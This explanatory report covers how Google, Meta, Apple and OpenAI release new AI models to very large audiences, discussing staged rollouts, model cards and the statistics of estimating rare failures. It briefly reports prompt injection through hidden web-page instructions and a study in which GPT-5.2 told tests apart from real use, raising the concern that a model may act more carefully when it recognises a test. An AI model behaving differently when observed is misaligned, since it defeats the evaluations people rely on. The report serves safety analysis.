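# Built-in distribution and the simultaneous release of new AI models to billions of users

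## How does a new AI model reach people who did not ask for it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and often images or actions, in response to a request. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and some of them also own products that billions of people were using before such models existed. Google runs a search engine and the Android phone system, Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Apple makes the iPhone, and Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Windows. These companies have built-in distribution, which means they can deliver a model through a product people already use, whether their own or a partner's, without waiting for people to download or select it.

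How quickly a new model reaches people matters because models fail in ways their developers do not foresee. They produce false statements that sound certain, give dangerous advice, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. Developers test for such faults before launch, but some are found only after outsiders start using the model. The number of people exposed to a fault then depends on how fast the audience grows and how long the company takes to notice and fix it.

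### From training to the user

Training produces a file of numbers, the model's parameters. The developer first adjusts them on a large body of text and images, then trains the model further on worked examples and graded attempts so that it follows instructions, and finally compresses it so that it takes less computing power to run. Apple followed this sequence for the models behind its Siri assistant. A computer has to load the finished file and run it for every request, and people need a way to send requests.

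Meta's model Muse Spark reaches people in several ways at once. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that outside programmers could now use version 1.1 through a public API. Meta had also built Muse Spark into its assistant, Meta AI. Meta AI has its own app, but Zuckerberg said people use it most in WhatsApp.

A programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. A developer working for an online shop, for example, writes software that passes customers' questions to the model and displays the answers. The developer picks the model by name and normally decides when to move to a newer one. Google offers its Gemini 4 Hydrogen model this way, and *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (Digital Matters, 2026) guides people through that decision, covering what a small site's chatbot would cost on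 Hydrogen and how to migrate from an older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A site owner who does nothing stays on the old model, at least until Google retires it. New models therefore spread unevenly through an API, as each developer decides whether to switch. More than 9 million developers a month were building with Google's models in July 2026, according to the company's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Someone outside Google chose the model for the shop's customers and had a reason to check that it worked.

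The second route is an app or website that people open to talk to a model, such as the Gemini app or ChatGPT. These users have chosen the product, but often not the model inside it. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that from October 9, 2026, Google removed two stronger models from free Gemini accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Google gave no reason on its help pages.

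In the third route, the model appears in a product that people opened for another purpose. A surface is any place where the model's output appears, such as the summary above search results or the assistant inside a messaging app. Some people seek these out, but others only came to look up a train time or answer a friend. A model can also affect people without a surface, through output they never see. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta began using its Muse models to classify and summarize videos, and the results feed the systems that decide what people see on apps such as Instagram.

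### Default models and model swaps

The default model is the one that answers when the user hasn't chosen one. In a model swap, a company replaces the default model but keeps the product around it. Google has done this repeatedly in Search. Google's *Just ask anything* describes one such swap, which made Gemini 3 the worldwide default for AI Overviews, the summaries on the results page.

In a more recent swap, on November 12, 2026, Stein (2026) announced on Google's blog, in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, that the company was bringing Hydrogen to Search globally. It went live worldwide that day in AI Mode, the conversational part of Search, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, reported that it had become the default there for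 all users and that Google was also using it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Searchers did not have to install anything or change a setting to get the new model.

People who do not read technology news could easily miss the release of a new model, because the web address and search box stay the same and only the answers change. In *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, Sood (2026) told readers to expect better handling of typing errors and of several questions at once, along with more images, comparison tables and interactive tools. A searcher might notice some of these changes without guessing the cause, since generated answers vary from one search to the next anyway. The cause is even harder to infer in AI Overviews, where two questions typed a minute apart may reach different models if only the hardest questions go to Hydrogen.

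People who track Search professionally had a further difficulty because the model swap came two days into a core update, one of Google's periodic broad revisions of how it ranks web pages. Anyone who saw worse answers that week had at least two possible explanations, and only Google could confidently tell them apart.

### Where the model runs

Google could change Search in a day because the model runs on Google's own computers. In what engineers call a server-side change, the company directs incoming requests to a different model, and the switch takes effect with the next request. Meta AI and ChatGPT work the same way. A company can also switch gradually, sending one request in a hundred to the new model and raising the share over days or weeks, and it can start before any public announcement. A launch date on a blog is therefore weak evidence of when people outside the company first used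 the model.

An on-device model is stored on the user's phone or computer and changes only when the device receives new files. Apple's current generation of AI features uses two on-device models and three that run on servers. The smaller on-device model has 3 billion parameters. The larger has 20 billion, stored in the phone's flash memory, and activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time depending on the request. It runs only on Apple's most capable chips.

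Several of these models power Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple released in September 2026. Apple calls the five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quoted an Apple executive, Subramanya, explaining that Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) also said Gemini was used in training. Siri AI is not a renamed version of Gemini, though Apple's most capable server model does run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers.

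Siri AI reached iPhones with a system update, iOS 27, and its path was much slower than Hydrogen's. Apple gave developers a test version on June 8 and promised the public one for July, as MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) recorded. The general release followed on September 14, fourteen weeks after the first outsiders could try it. Even then the audience did not arrive together:

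- Owners had to get the update onto their phones. Free Press Journal (2026) walked readers through the menus, from Settings to General to Software Update.
- The update runs on the iPhone 11 and later, but the AI features need newer hardware, as Das Gupta, in *Apple Releases iOS 27 Developer Beta with New Siri*, noted.
- Apple still labeled Siri AI a "beta" at launch and offered it only in English, with five more languages due in October, according to Gizmodo.
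- iPhone and iPad users in the European Union did not get it at all. In Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that obliges large platforms to open up to competitors. Mac users in the EU were not affected.

Siri AI arrives with a software update but runs only partly on the phone. The rest of the work happens on Apple's servers, where Apple can replace a model without updating the phone. Faults in the two parts would need different repairs, and a repair to the phone part takes longer to reach everyone. A fault or repair on the phone can also affect other companies' apps, because outside developers can build on the same on-device model that powers Apple's own features, according to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*.

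### How large the audiences are

Companies' audience figures are hard to compare because some count people who chose an AI product, some count people who saw its output while doing something else, and some count devices or requests instead of people. The figure for AI Overviews is more than a year old and comes from a machine-written summary, published by the brokerage Moomoo, of an Alphabet earnings call. Apple has two figures of 2.5 billion, and neither counts Siri AI users. In January, Apple (2026) reported 2.5 billion active devices of all kinds. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple* (2026) reports that Lilian Rincon, an Apple vice president, gave the other figure, for daily requests to Siri, on September 9. Siri AI's general release came five days later, so that figure reflects demand for the old assistant. Meta's latest total for its apps comes from *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga,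 2026).

| Product | Reported figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews in Google Search | over 2 billion users | October 2025 | People who see the output while searching | Moomoo |
| AI Mode in Google Search | over 1 billion a month | July 2026 | People who use the conversational mode, whether they opened it directly or came from an Overview | Pichai |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion a month | October 2026 | People who chose the product | Rijo |
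| ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products | 1.2 billion a week | September 2026 | People who chose the product | OpenAI |
| Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp | 3.64 billion a day | July–September 2026 | Users of the apps, whether or not they use Meta AI | Veiga |
| Muse, Meta's personal agent | over 10 million accounts | October 2026 | People in the US and Canada who signed up | Veiga |
| Siri | over 2.5 billion requests a day | September 2026 | Requests, before Siri AI's general release | Search Engine Roundtable |
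| Apple devices | over 2.5 billion | January 2026 | Devices, including some too old for Siri AI | Apple |

The two Meta rows show that Meta can reach far more people than have chosen to sign up for Muse. About 10 million people had signed up roughly two months after its launch, while 3.64 billion open one of Meta's apps on an average day. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the Muse figure covers two countries and the other covers the world. The table lacks the most important figure, the number of people who use Meta AI. Zuckerberg said in July that daily use had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant around Muse Spark, but he gave no total. Similarly, a count of Windows computers would not show how many people use Copilot.

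Google's rows are hard to classify because the company has merged AI Overviews and AI Mode into one experience. A person who reads a summary can type a follow-up question beneath it, which opens a conversation. That person has perhaps only partly chosen to use an AI product. AI Mode's billion monthly users probably include many who never set out to find it.

A sudden mass launch requires a large existing audience whose default model the company can change from its own servers. ChatGPT shows that owning a phone system or a search engine is not the only way to get one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026, and it built that audience without an operating system of its own, though doing so took years. It can now change the default model for all of them at once. Built-in distribution is the quickest way to get such an audience, because the users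 were there before the AI. It also reaches people who may not know that they are using a new model, or any model, and who may be less ready to doubt what they read.

### Two claims about launch and repair

Two claims about built-in distribution pull in opposite directions.

Replacing the default model in an existing product shortens the observation window, the time between a model's first use by outsiders and its use by most of the audience. When people adopt a product by choice, this delay occurs without planning. Enthusiasts come first and run into the early faults, and the developer can fix some of these before the majority arrives. Switching everyone at once removes that delay. The company can deliberately restore it through a staged release, giving the model to successively larger groups and watching for problems between steps.

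The other claim is that central ownership makes mistakes faster to fix. A company that owns the model, the servers and the product where people use the model can return everyone to the previous version without persuading thousands of developers to change their software or millions of people to install an update. The strong form of this claim is that a short observation window does little harm, because the company can undo a mistake within a day, even if it has already spread widely.

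A rough calculation shows how the claims bear on each other. Suppose a service answers *q* requests a day and a fault spoils a share *p* of them. Let *D* be the detection lag, the days from the first failure until the developer recognizes a problem, and *R* the response lag, the days from then until a fix has reached all users. The number of spoiled answers is

*N* = *q* × *p* × (*D* + *R*).

On a service with Siri's 2.5 billion daily requests, a fault in one request per million produces 2,500 wrong answers a day. If the company needs two days to recognize the fault and one more to fix it, the total reaches 7,500. A service a hundredth of the size would produce 75 in the same three days. To do no more damage than the small service, the large one would have to be completely repaired within about 43 minutes of the first failure.

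The formula is crude. It gives all faults equal weight, however serious they are, and counts the whole audience as having the new model from the first day, which a staged release would prevent. It also makes *D* independent of *q*, although a fault that occurs 2,500 times a day should be noticed sooner than one that occurs 25 times, if the people affected recognize it and can report it. Central ownership affects *R* most directly and does much less for *D*, because a company cannot withdraw a model over a fault it has not yet noticed.

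## Do companies with built-in distribution skip staged release?

Companies with built-in distribution mostly do not skip staged release, but the models they stage most carefully are often ones that few people will use. Google has the fullest dated record, because it put a series of models into the same search engine between late 2025 and late 2026. It gave several of them days or weeks of limited use first. The model that became the default for everyone in AI Mode is not known to have had a limited-use period that included anyone outside Google.

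Staged release is older than any of these products. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI staged the release by model size rather than by audience, since anyone could download each version on the day it came out. OpenAI could not take a version back once others had copied the file, so any delay had to come before release.

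Google staged the release of its first AI answers in Search, showing them for about a year only to people who volunteered for a trial. In May 2024, it opened AI Overviews to all US users, and embarrassing errors surfaced within days. A long trial does not guarantee that a company learns what it needs to know before a wider release.

### Gemini 3 took about ten weeks

Gemini 3 seemed to arrive much faster because Google added it to Search on the day it launched, November 18, 2025, but at first only US subscribers who selected it could use it there. On November 26, Google began sending some subscribers' questions to it automatically, even if they hadn't selected it. Gemini 3 became the worldwide default for AI Overviews in late January 2026.

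The model was therefore in Search on "day one", but most Search users did not have it yet. The observation window was about ten weeks. The audience grew in a sensible order, because the first users had asked for the new model and knew they were using it, which made them better placed than most to notice when it went wrong.

Ten weeks may overstate how long outsiders had used the model, because Gemini 3 is a family of models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list of the company's safety summaries, lists Gemini 3 Pro on November 18 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash on December 17. If AI Overviews moved to Flash, outsiders had used that model for about six weeks. Earlier use of Pro could have revealed Flash's faults only where the two models share them.

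### Argon and Carbon went to cyber defenders first

Google released the Gemini 4 models separately. It announced the first, Argon, on September 30, 2026. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that only a select group of trusted cyber defenders could use it at first. They got access through the Fairwind Program, which Google had set up at the start of that month. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the program's members as trusted cloud customers, government agencies and cybersecurity partners.

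A model that can find weaknesses in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it, so through Fairwind, Google wants to give it to the repairers first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* lists governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of high-priority members. These members can use the model without some of the refusals and filters that stop ordinary users from getting help with an attack. According to Kovacs, Google said Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. With early access, the maker of such software can fix the flaw before an attacker with the same model finds it.

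Kanchwala wrote in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top consumer plan, would get access next. Google gave no date for them, but they waited only thirteen days. On October 13, Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The post's page title called Argon "available for everyone", although consumers needed a paid product to use it.

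Google released Carbon, a stronger model, in the same way. Fairwind members got it on October 28, and the wider release began on November 10, again thirteen days later. According to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026), Google had promised the wider release "as soon as possible" once it had gathered feedback and worked on the guardrails. The identical waits might mean that Google followed a schedule rather than basing their length on the findings, though two cases are too few to tell.

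Even after November 10, very few Search users were using Carbon there. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) lists the conditions. Users had to be at least 18, live in a supported country, and have a personal Google account and an Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the US. They then had to select Carbon from a menu in AI Mode, and Google capped daily use. Another model, Neon, reached subscribers in Search in early December.

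These are real staged releases, but Google designed the first step around one danger, that attackers would use the model to break into computer systems. A hospital's security team looking for flaws in its software is unlikely to notice that the model gives bad advice about medicines or misreads a question in Portuguese. The team is also using a less restricted version than the public will get. Its experience can help Google decide which requests to block, but shows less about how the finished guardrails treat ordinary questions. The later release to subscribers probably exposes more everyday faults.

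Google has applied the same rule to cheaper models, restricting two of them because they could be used to attack other people's computers. In July 2026 it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its inexpensive Flash model that specializes in finding and patching vulnerabilities. Google limited it to governments and trusted partners, citing the "dual-use nature of this technology" (Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*). SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that Google released the next version as a general model and a cyber model, and offered the cyber model through Fairwind. The cyber model scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting vulnerabilities in code.

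### Hydrogen went to everyone on its first public day

On November 12, Google published two blog posts, both stamped 18:00 UTC. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model, and Stein's post announced its arrival in Search worldwide. Google's API changelog, as summarized by Digital Matters, also lists Hydrogen as generally available from that day. Developers, app users and searchers could all start using it at once, so the known observation window was zero.

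The true window may have been longer. Google could have tried Hydrogen on a small share of live searches before the announcement, or paid outsiders to test it under a confidentiality agreement. Either would count as outside use, and it would be surprising if Google had done neither for a change to its most valuable product. But no dates or numbers for such a trial are public, and people in a silent trial would not have known to look for faults.

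It is also unclear whether Google moved searches over to Hydrogen in steps. Sood wrote that Google "is rolling out" the model to all Search users, which could describe an increase over hours or weeks, but gave no percentages or end date. Companies use "rolling out" loosely, so the phrase is weak evidence either way. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) used the past tense, suggesting that the launch was complete. A gradual launch that finished the same afternoon could reveal a crash, but would be unlikely to reveal a pattern of bad advice that takes people days to recognize.

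Google did limit Hydrogen in one way, by using it only for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, as Southern reported. This reduces the number of answers at risk in the product with the larger audience, but cost or quality explains the limit better than safety does. A stronger model is wasted on easy questions, and hard questions are where a model is most likely to be wrong and the person asking is least able to tell.

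Google also released the upgrade in all of AI Mode's supported languages at once. Many people would soon notice a fault in English, including most of the journalists who write about Search, but a fault in a language with few speakers could last much longer.

The new model may also affect which web pages an answer draws on, as well as its wording. Search breaks a complicated question into smaller ones and looks them all up at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. Stein said Hydrogen's reasoning "supercharges" this technique and leads people to a broader range of links. If so, a model that had behaved well in a chat app could still fail in Search by choosing worse pages.

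### Apple and Meta staged different things

Apple took far longer to roll out Siri AI. Developers had access to it for fourteen weeks before the general release, which launched only in English.

Much of this caution is due to the system update, which includes thousands of other changes, can stop a phone from working and is hard to reverse. Apple would have tested the update for months even without a new assistant. It can replace the assistant's server models outside that schedule, without a new round of public testing. So although the fourteen weeks accurately reflect how Apple introduced Siri AI, they are a poor guide to how it will introduce the next server model.

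Meta's release order was closer to the reverse of the one Google used for Argon. By the time Zuckerberg announced the public API in July 2026, Meta's assistant had already been running on Muse Spark long enough for its daily use to grow. So Meta's own audience seems to have used this family of models before most outside developers could examine it. Muse's early users had to sign up, so they were a self-selected group, like Gemini 3's early users.

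The table compares the launches. For models that never became a default, the last column shows how long the next group waited for access after the first people outside the company got it.

| Launch | First known outside users | Later steps | Observation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews, US | Volunteers in trials | All US users, May 2024 | About a year |
| Gemini 3 in Search | US subscribers who selected it, November 18, 2025 | Automatic routing for subscribers, November 26; global default in AI Overviews, late January 2026 | About ten weeks, or less if the default was a later Gemini 3 model |
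| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders, September 30, 2026 | Paying users, October 13 | 13 days before paying users |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Vetted defenders, October 28, 2026 | Ultra subscribers, paying developers and businesses, November 10 | 13 days before paying users |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen in AI Mode | All users, November 12, 2026 | None announced | None known |
| Siri AI | Developers, June 8, 2026 | General release in English, September 14 | At least 14 weeks |

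### What Google published about safety

A short observation window would matter less if outsiders could read beforehand what the company had tested. Google has sometimes released a model before publishing its model card, a short account of the model's design, known limits and safety results. In spring 2025, people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its card was still missing. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2 that testing had taken place and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) found the card still unpublished a week later. When British lawmakers later complained about the delay, the company replied that it stood by its testing and that the UK government's AI Security Institute had been among the testers, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

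Google was faster with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, whose model card is dated the day of the launch. A separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, covers severe dangers such as help with chemical or biological weapons. Google DeepMind called its own estimates of those harms "highly uncertain" because of a lack of historical data. Argon's model card is dated October 13, as is Dragan and Popa's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The public could therefore read about Argon's safety on the day it became widely available, thirteen days after the first defenders began using it.

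There is less evidence about the two newer models, Carbon and Hydrogen. Franzen noted that Google had not released a technical report when Carbon went to defenders. Google DeepMind's list of model cards still had none for Carbon after a November 5 update, over a week after defenders began using the model. Neither Sood nor Newsroom America mentions a safety document for Hydrogen, though Google may well have published one, as it has for several of the cheaper Flash models. But people who type a question into a search box do not read model cards, so a card would protect them only if researchers had time to read it and object before the launch.

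Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes roughly eighty pages to what the industry calls frontier safety, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. It devotes at most a page to post-launch monitoring and account enforcement combined. Page counts are a rough measure of Google's priorities, and a company may monitor a great deal without describing it. Still, the report shares Fairwind's emphasis on rare, very large harms that someone causes on purpose.

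### Are default models a lower risk?

Prices are consistent with the idea that companies stage their most capable models and release weaker, cheaper ones quickly, but don't establish it. Companies bill API customers by the token, a fragment of a word. Digital Matters gives Hydrogen's price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. From December 1, Argon and Carbon each cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Only Hydrogen, of the three, has a free tier.

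Cost may also explain much of the staging. Google can afford to run a cheap model for a billion people but probably not Carbon, so Carbon would have gone to subscribers first even if nobody at Google had worried about safety. The same may be true of Gemini 3's first weeks in Search. A company that stages a release to save money gets an equally useful observation window, but that window is likely to disappear once a good enough model becomes cheap to run.

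Capability fits the pattern less well. Google reports that Hydrogen scores 51 at its "high" thinking level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Argon scores 50, and Hydrogen reaches 54 at its highest setting. Google released Hydrogen to everyone at once, six weeks after it had considered the slightly lower-scoring Argon powerful enough to need a period with vetted users.

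That is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the index measures general ability, and two models with the same score can differ in their skill at breaking into computers. Google recommends Carbon for security work and Hydrogen for everyday coding, agents and documents. The version in Search may also think for less time than the version tested for the index, because searchers expect an answer almost immediately.

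There is a good argument that holding Hydrogen back would have done little to prevent deliberate misuse. By November 12 anyone with a credit card could already use Argon, and many could use Carbon. An attacker gains little from free access to a third model that is no better at attacking. On this view, the important decision came on October 13, when Argon left Fairwind after a staged period.

The argument for releasing Hydrogen quickly is weaker when the danger is ordinary error. Models from one family can differ in the faults that matter in Search, so the 43 days Google spent watching a close relative, Argon, in outside use are only limited evidence about Hydrogen. Carbon and Argon, for example, ranked differently depending on the test. Franzen reported that Carbon had a higher hallucination rate than Argon on an independent test of factual knowledge, meaning that it more often gave false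 answers with confidence. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Google's own tests, Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon.

The same holds for prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in a web page for a model to follow. Constantin reported that no evaluated attack on one benchmark succeeded against Carbon, while 0.7% succeeded against Argon. This weakness matters a great deal for Hydrogen, which reads the open web for everyone who uses Search, and the results for Carbon and Argon can't substitute for results from Hydrogen itself.

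A better argument for speed is that delay can also harm users. Google says Hydrogen makes less than a fifth as many fabricated claims as Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model Hydrogen replaced in Search was about as unreliable as 3.8 Flash, each day of delay would have left people with answers containing about five times as many fabricated claims.

The formula from the previous section can be extended to compare the two costs. Let *f* be the share of answers in which the new model invents something, and 5*f* the share for the old one. Keeping nearly everyone on the old model for *W* days then adds 4*f* × *W* inventions for each daily request. Suppose the new model also has a serious fault that the old one lacked, in a share *p* of answers, and that one such failure is as bad as *w* ordinary inventions. Let *s* be the chance that the fault exists and that waiting would reveal it. Waiting is worthwhile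 if

*s* × *w* × *p* × (*D* + *R*) > 4 × *f* × *W*.

The number of requests cancels out because it multiplies both sides. This example assumes one invention per thousand answers, a serious fault in one answer per million, three days to notice and repair it, and a thirteen-day wait, as with Argon. Even if the fault certainly exists and waiting would certainly reveal it, waiting is worthwhile only if one serious failure is more than about 17,000 times as bad as an ordinary invention. With a one-day wait, the threshold falls to about 1,300.

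These inputs are made up, except for the thirteen days and the fivefold improvement, which comes from Google's own comparison and may not carry over to Search. But they help show that the disagreement depends on what kind of fault people have in mind. People thinking of a wrong opening time should want the better model released immediately. If they have in mind advice that leads a person to take a fatal dose, they could reasonably accept thousands of wrong opening times to prevent it, and would want a delay even for a model that is better on average.

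Audience size matters more in deciding which model to stage most carefully. If a million of AI Mode's billion monthly users chose Carbon, which is a guess, Hydrogen could do the same total damage with a thousandth of the harm per user. Carbon's users have also paid for it, picked it from a menu and probably know what it is, unlike many of Hydrogen's. For everyday errors, the case for a staged release is therefore stronger for Hydrogen, the default model, but going by its public record, Google staged Carbon more carefully.

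A company can stage the release of a default model in less than thirteen days and without giving it to experts first. Google could give a new model to one percent of AI Mode's monthly audience, about ten million people, and keep the other 99% on the old model for a day or two, a comparatively small delay. It may have done this with Hydrogen on or before November 12, but it has published nothing that would let an outsider check.

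## What can tests and gradual launches catch?

Pre-launch tests are good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. A gradual launch can expose some of the faults that tests missed, but how much harm it prevents depends on how long it lasts, how the company detects faults, and how quickly it can fix them. Trying a new model on one percent of users for a day or two would catch less than one might expect.

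### What a clean test shows

Suppose a company gives a model *N* test prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the prompts are independent random draws from what people will really ask, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ exp(−*pN*).

This chance falls to 5% when *pN* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So after *N* clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

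A test of 100,000 prompts with no failures shows only that the model probably fails less than once in 33,000 answers. At a billion answers a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

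Some faults that matter are much rarer. Google's 2024 post *AI Overviews* gave one in 7 million unique queries as an upper limit for policy violations. As an illustration, if a fault occurred at exactly that rate, a test of 100,000 prompts would have a 1.4% chance of showing at least one failure, and ruling out that rate would take about 21 million trials without a failure. A service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 143 of these failures daily.

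Google could easily afford to run 21 million trials, since answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $80,000 at Hydrogen's public price. Judging the answers is harder. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 175,000 hours, so companies use another model as the grader. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would raise 2,100 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. But if it also misses half of the real failures, the company needs 42 million clean trials instead of 21 million. Running this many trials can work for a fault the company has already thought of, but it does little to catch one that nobody has described to the grader.

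The rule also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, which is doubtful because models can often distinguish the two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify its own past conversations as tests or real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, a test run with no failures could be misleading however many prompts it includes.

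### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of a failure without waiting for it to happen. Many of their methods rely on the randomness in a language model's output, which means the same question can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the thousandth time.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing a model only once on each question can miss harmful answers. They put 313 harmful questions to five small safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

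A year earlier, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had turned this hidden risk into a forecast. Let *r* be the chance that a particular question draws a harmful answer. The researchers measured *r* for between 100 and 1,000 questions and converted each value into a score, *s* = −ln(−ln *r*). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the score of the worst question should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, *M*:

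*s* = *a* + *b* × ln *M*.

They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst question in 100 draws a harmful answer one time in 1,000, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 100. The line then predicts harmful answers about 5% of the time for the worst question in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. A company could therefore learn from a small test that a large audience will probably find a question that regularly draws harmful answers, even if the test itself produced none.

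To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these questions to predict how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other questions was to get dangerous instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They are coarse, but they provide an estimate, while a test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

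The forecasts have not been tested anywhere near the scale of Search. The longest covered a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, but going from a thousand test questions to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, because checking every possible harmful answer would have taken too much computation. They also drew the test questions and the later questions from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their questions when the first ones fail.

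Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Testers who try only one version of a question may learn almost nothing about how the model would answer another.

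They could estimate such small chances because they did not wait for the original model to fail. They altered its internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered model, and then corrected for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one:

estimated rate = (1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (original probability ÷ altered probability),

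where *k* is the number of answers sampled. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is one in 10,000. The method reached rates of about that size with 500 samples per question.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a way to estimate the rate of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. The method takes a model's versions from before and after safety training, pushes the difference between them in reverse until the failure becomes common, measures the rate there, and extrapolates back. In the main example, a model writes a line of code that compares two secret passwords, sometimes in a way that leaks information. Two thousand tries usually show no failures either before or after training, so ordinary testing can't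 show whether the training helped. With about 1,000 graded answers, the method estimated rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the reference value.

A company that owns its model has the internal access that both methods need, but the published results come from small open models and prompts that the researchers chose. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers, as few as 200. But their prompts come from an artificial mathematical distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, keep the original model and devote more of the sampling to half-finished answers that look likely to go wrong.

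These methods can also separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models that all scored above 99.9% on the same tasks and found that their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. But some methods underestimate the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that one common approach, which searches for inputs that trigger such a failure, often finds none and then estimates the failure rate as zero.

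All of this work starts from a failure someone has already defined, but the embarrassing faults in a mass launch are often ones nobody anticipated. Finding those requires a large number of realistic questions.

### Replaying past conversations

A company with an existing audience can test a new model on realistic questions from its records of what people asked the previous one. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of this kind of test. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grading model counted the known kinds. After the launch, the team ran the same grading model on real conversations to see whether the forecasts from the test had been right.

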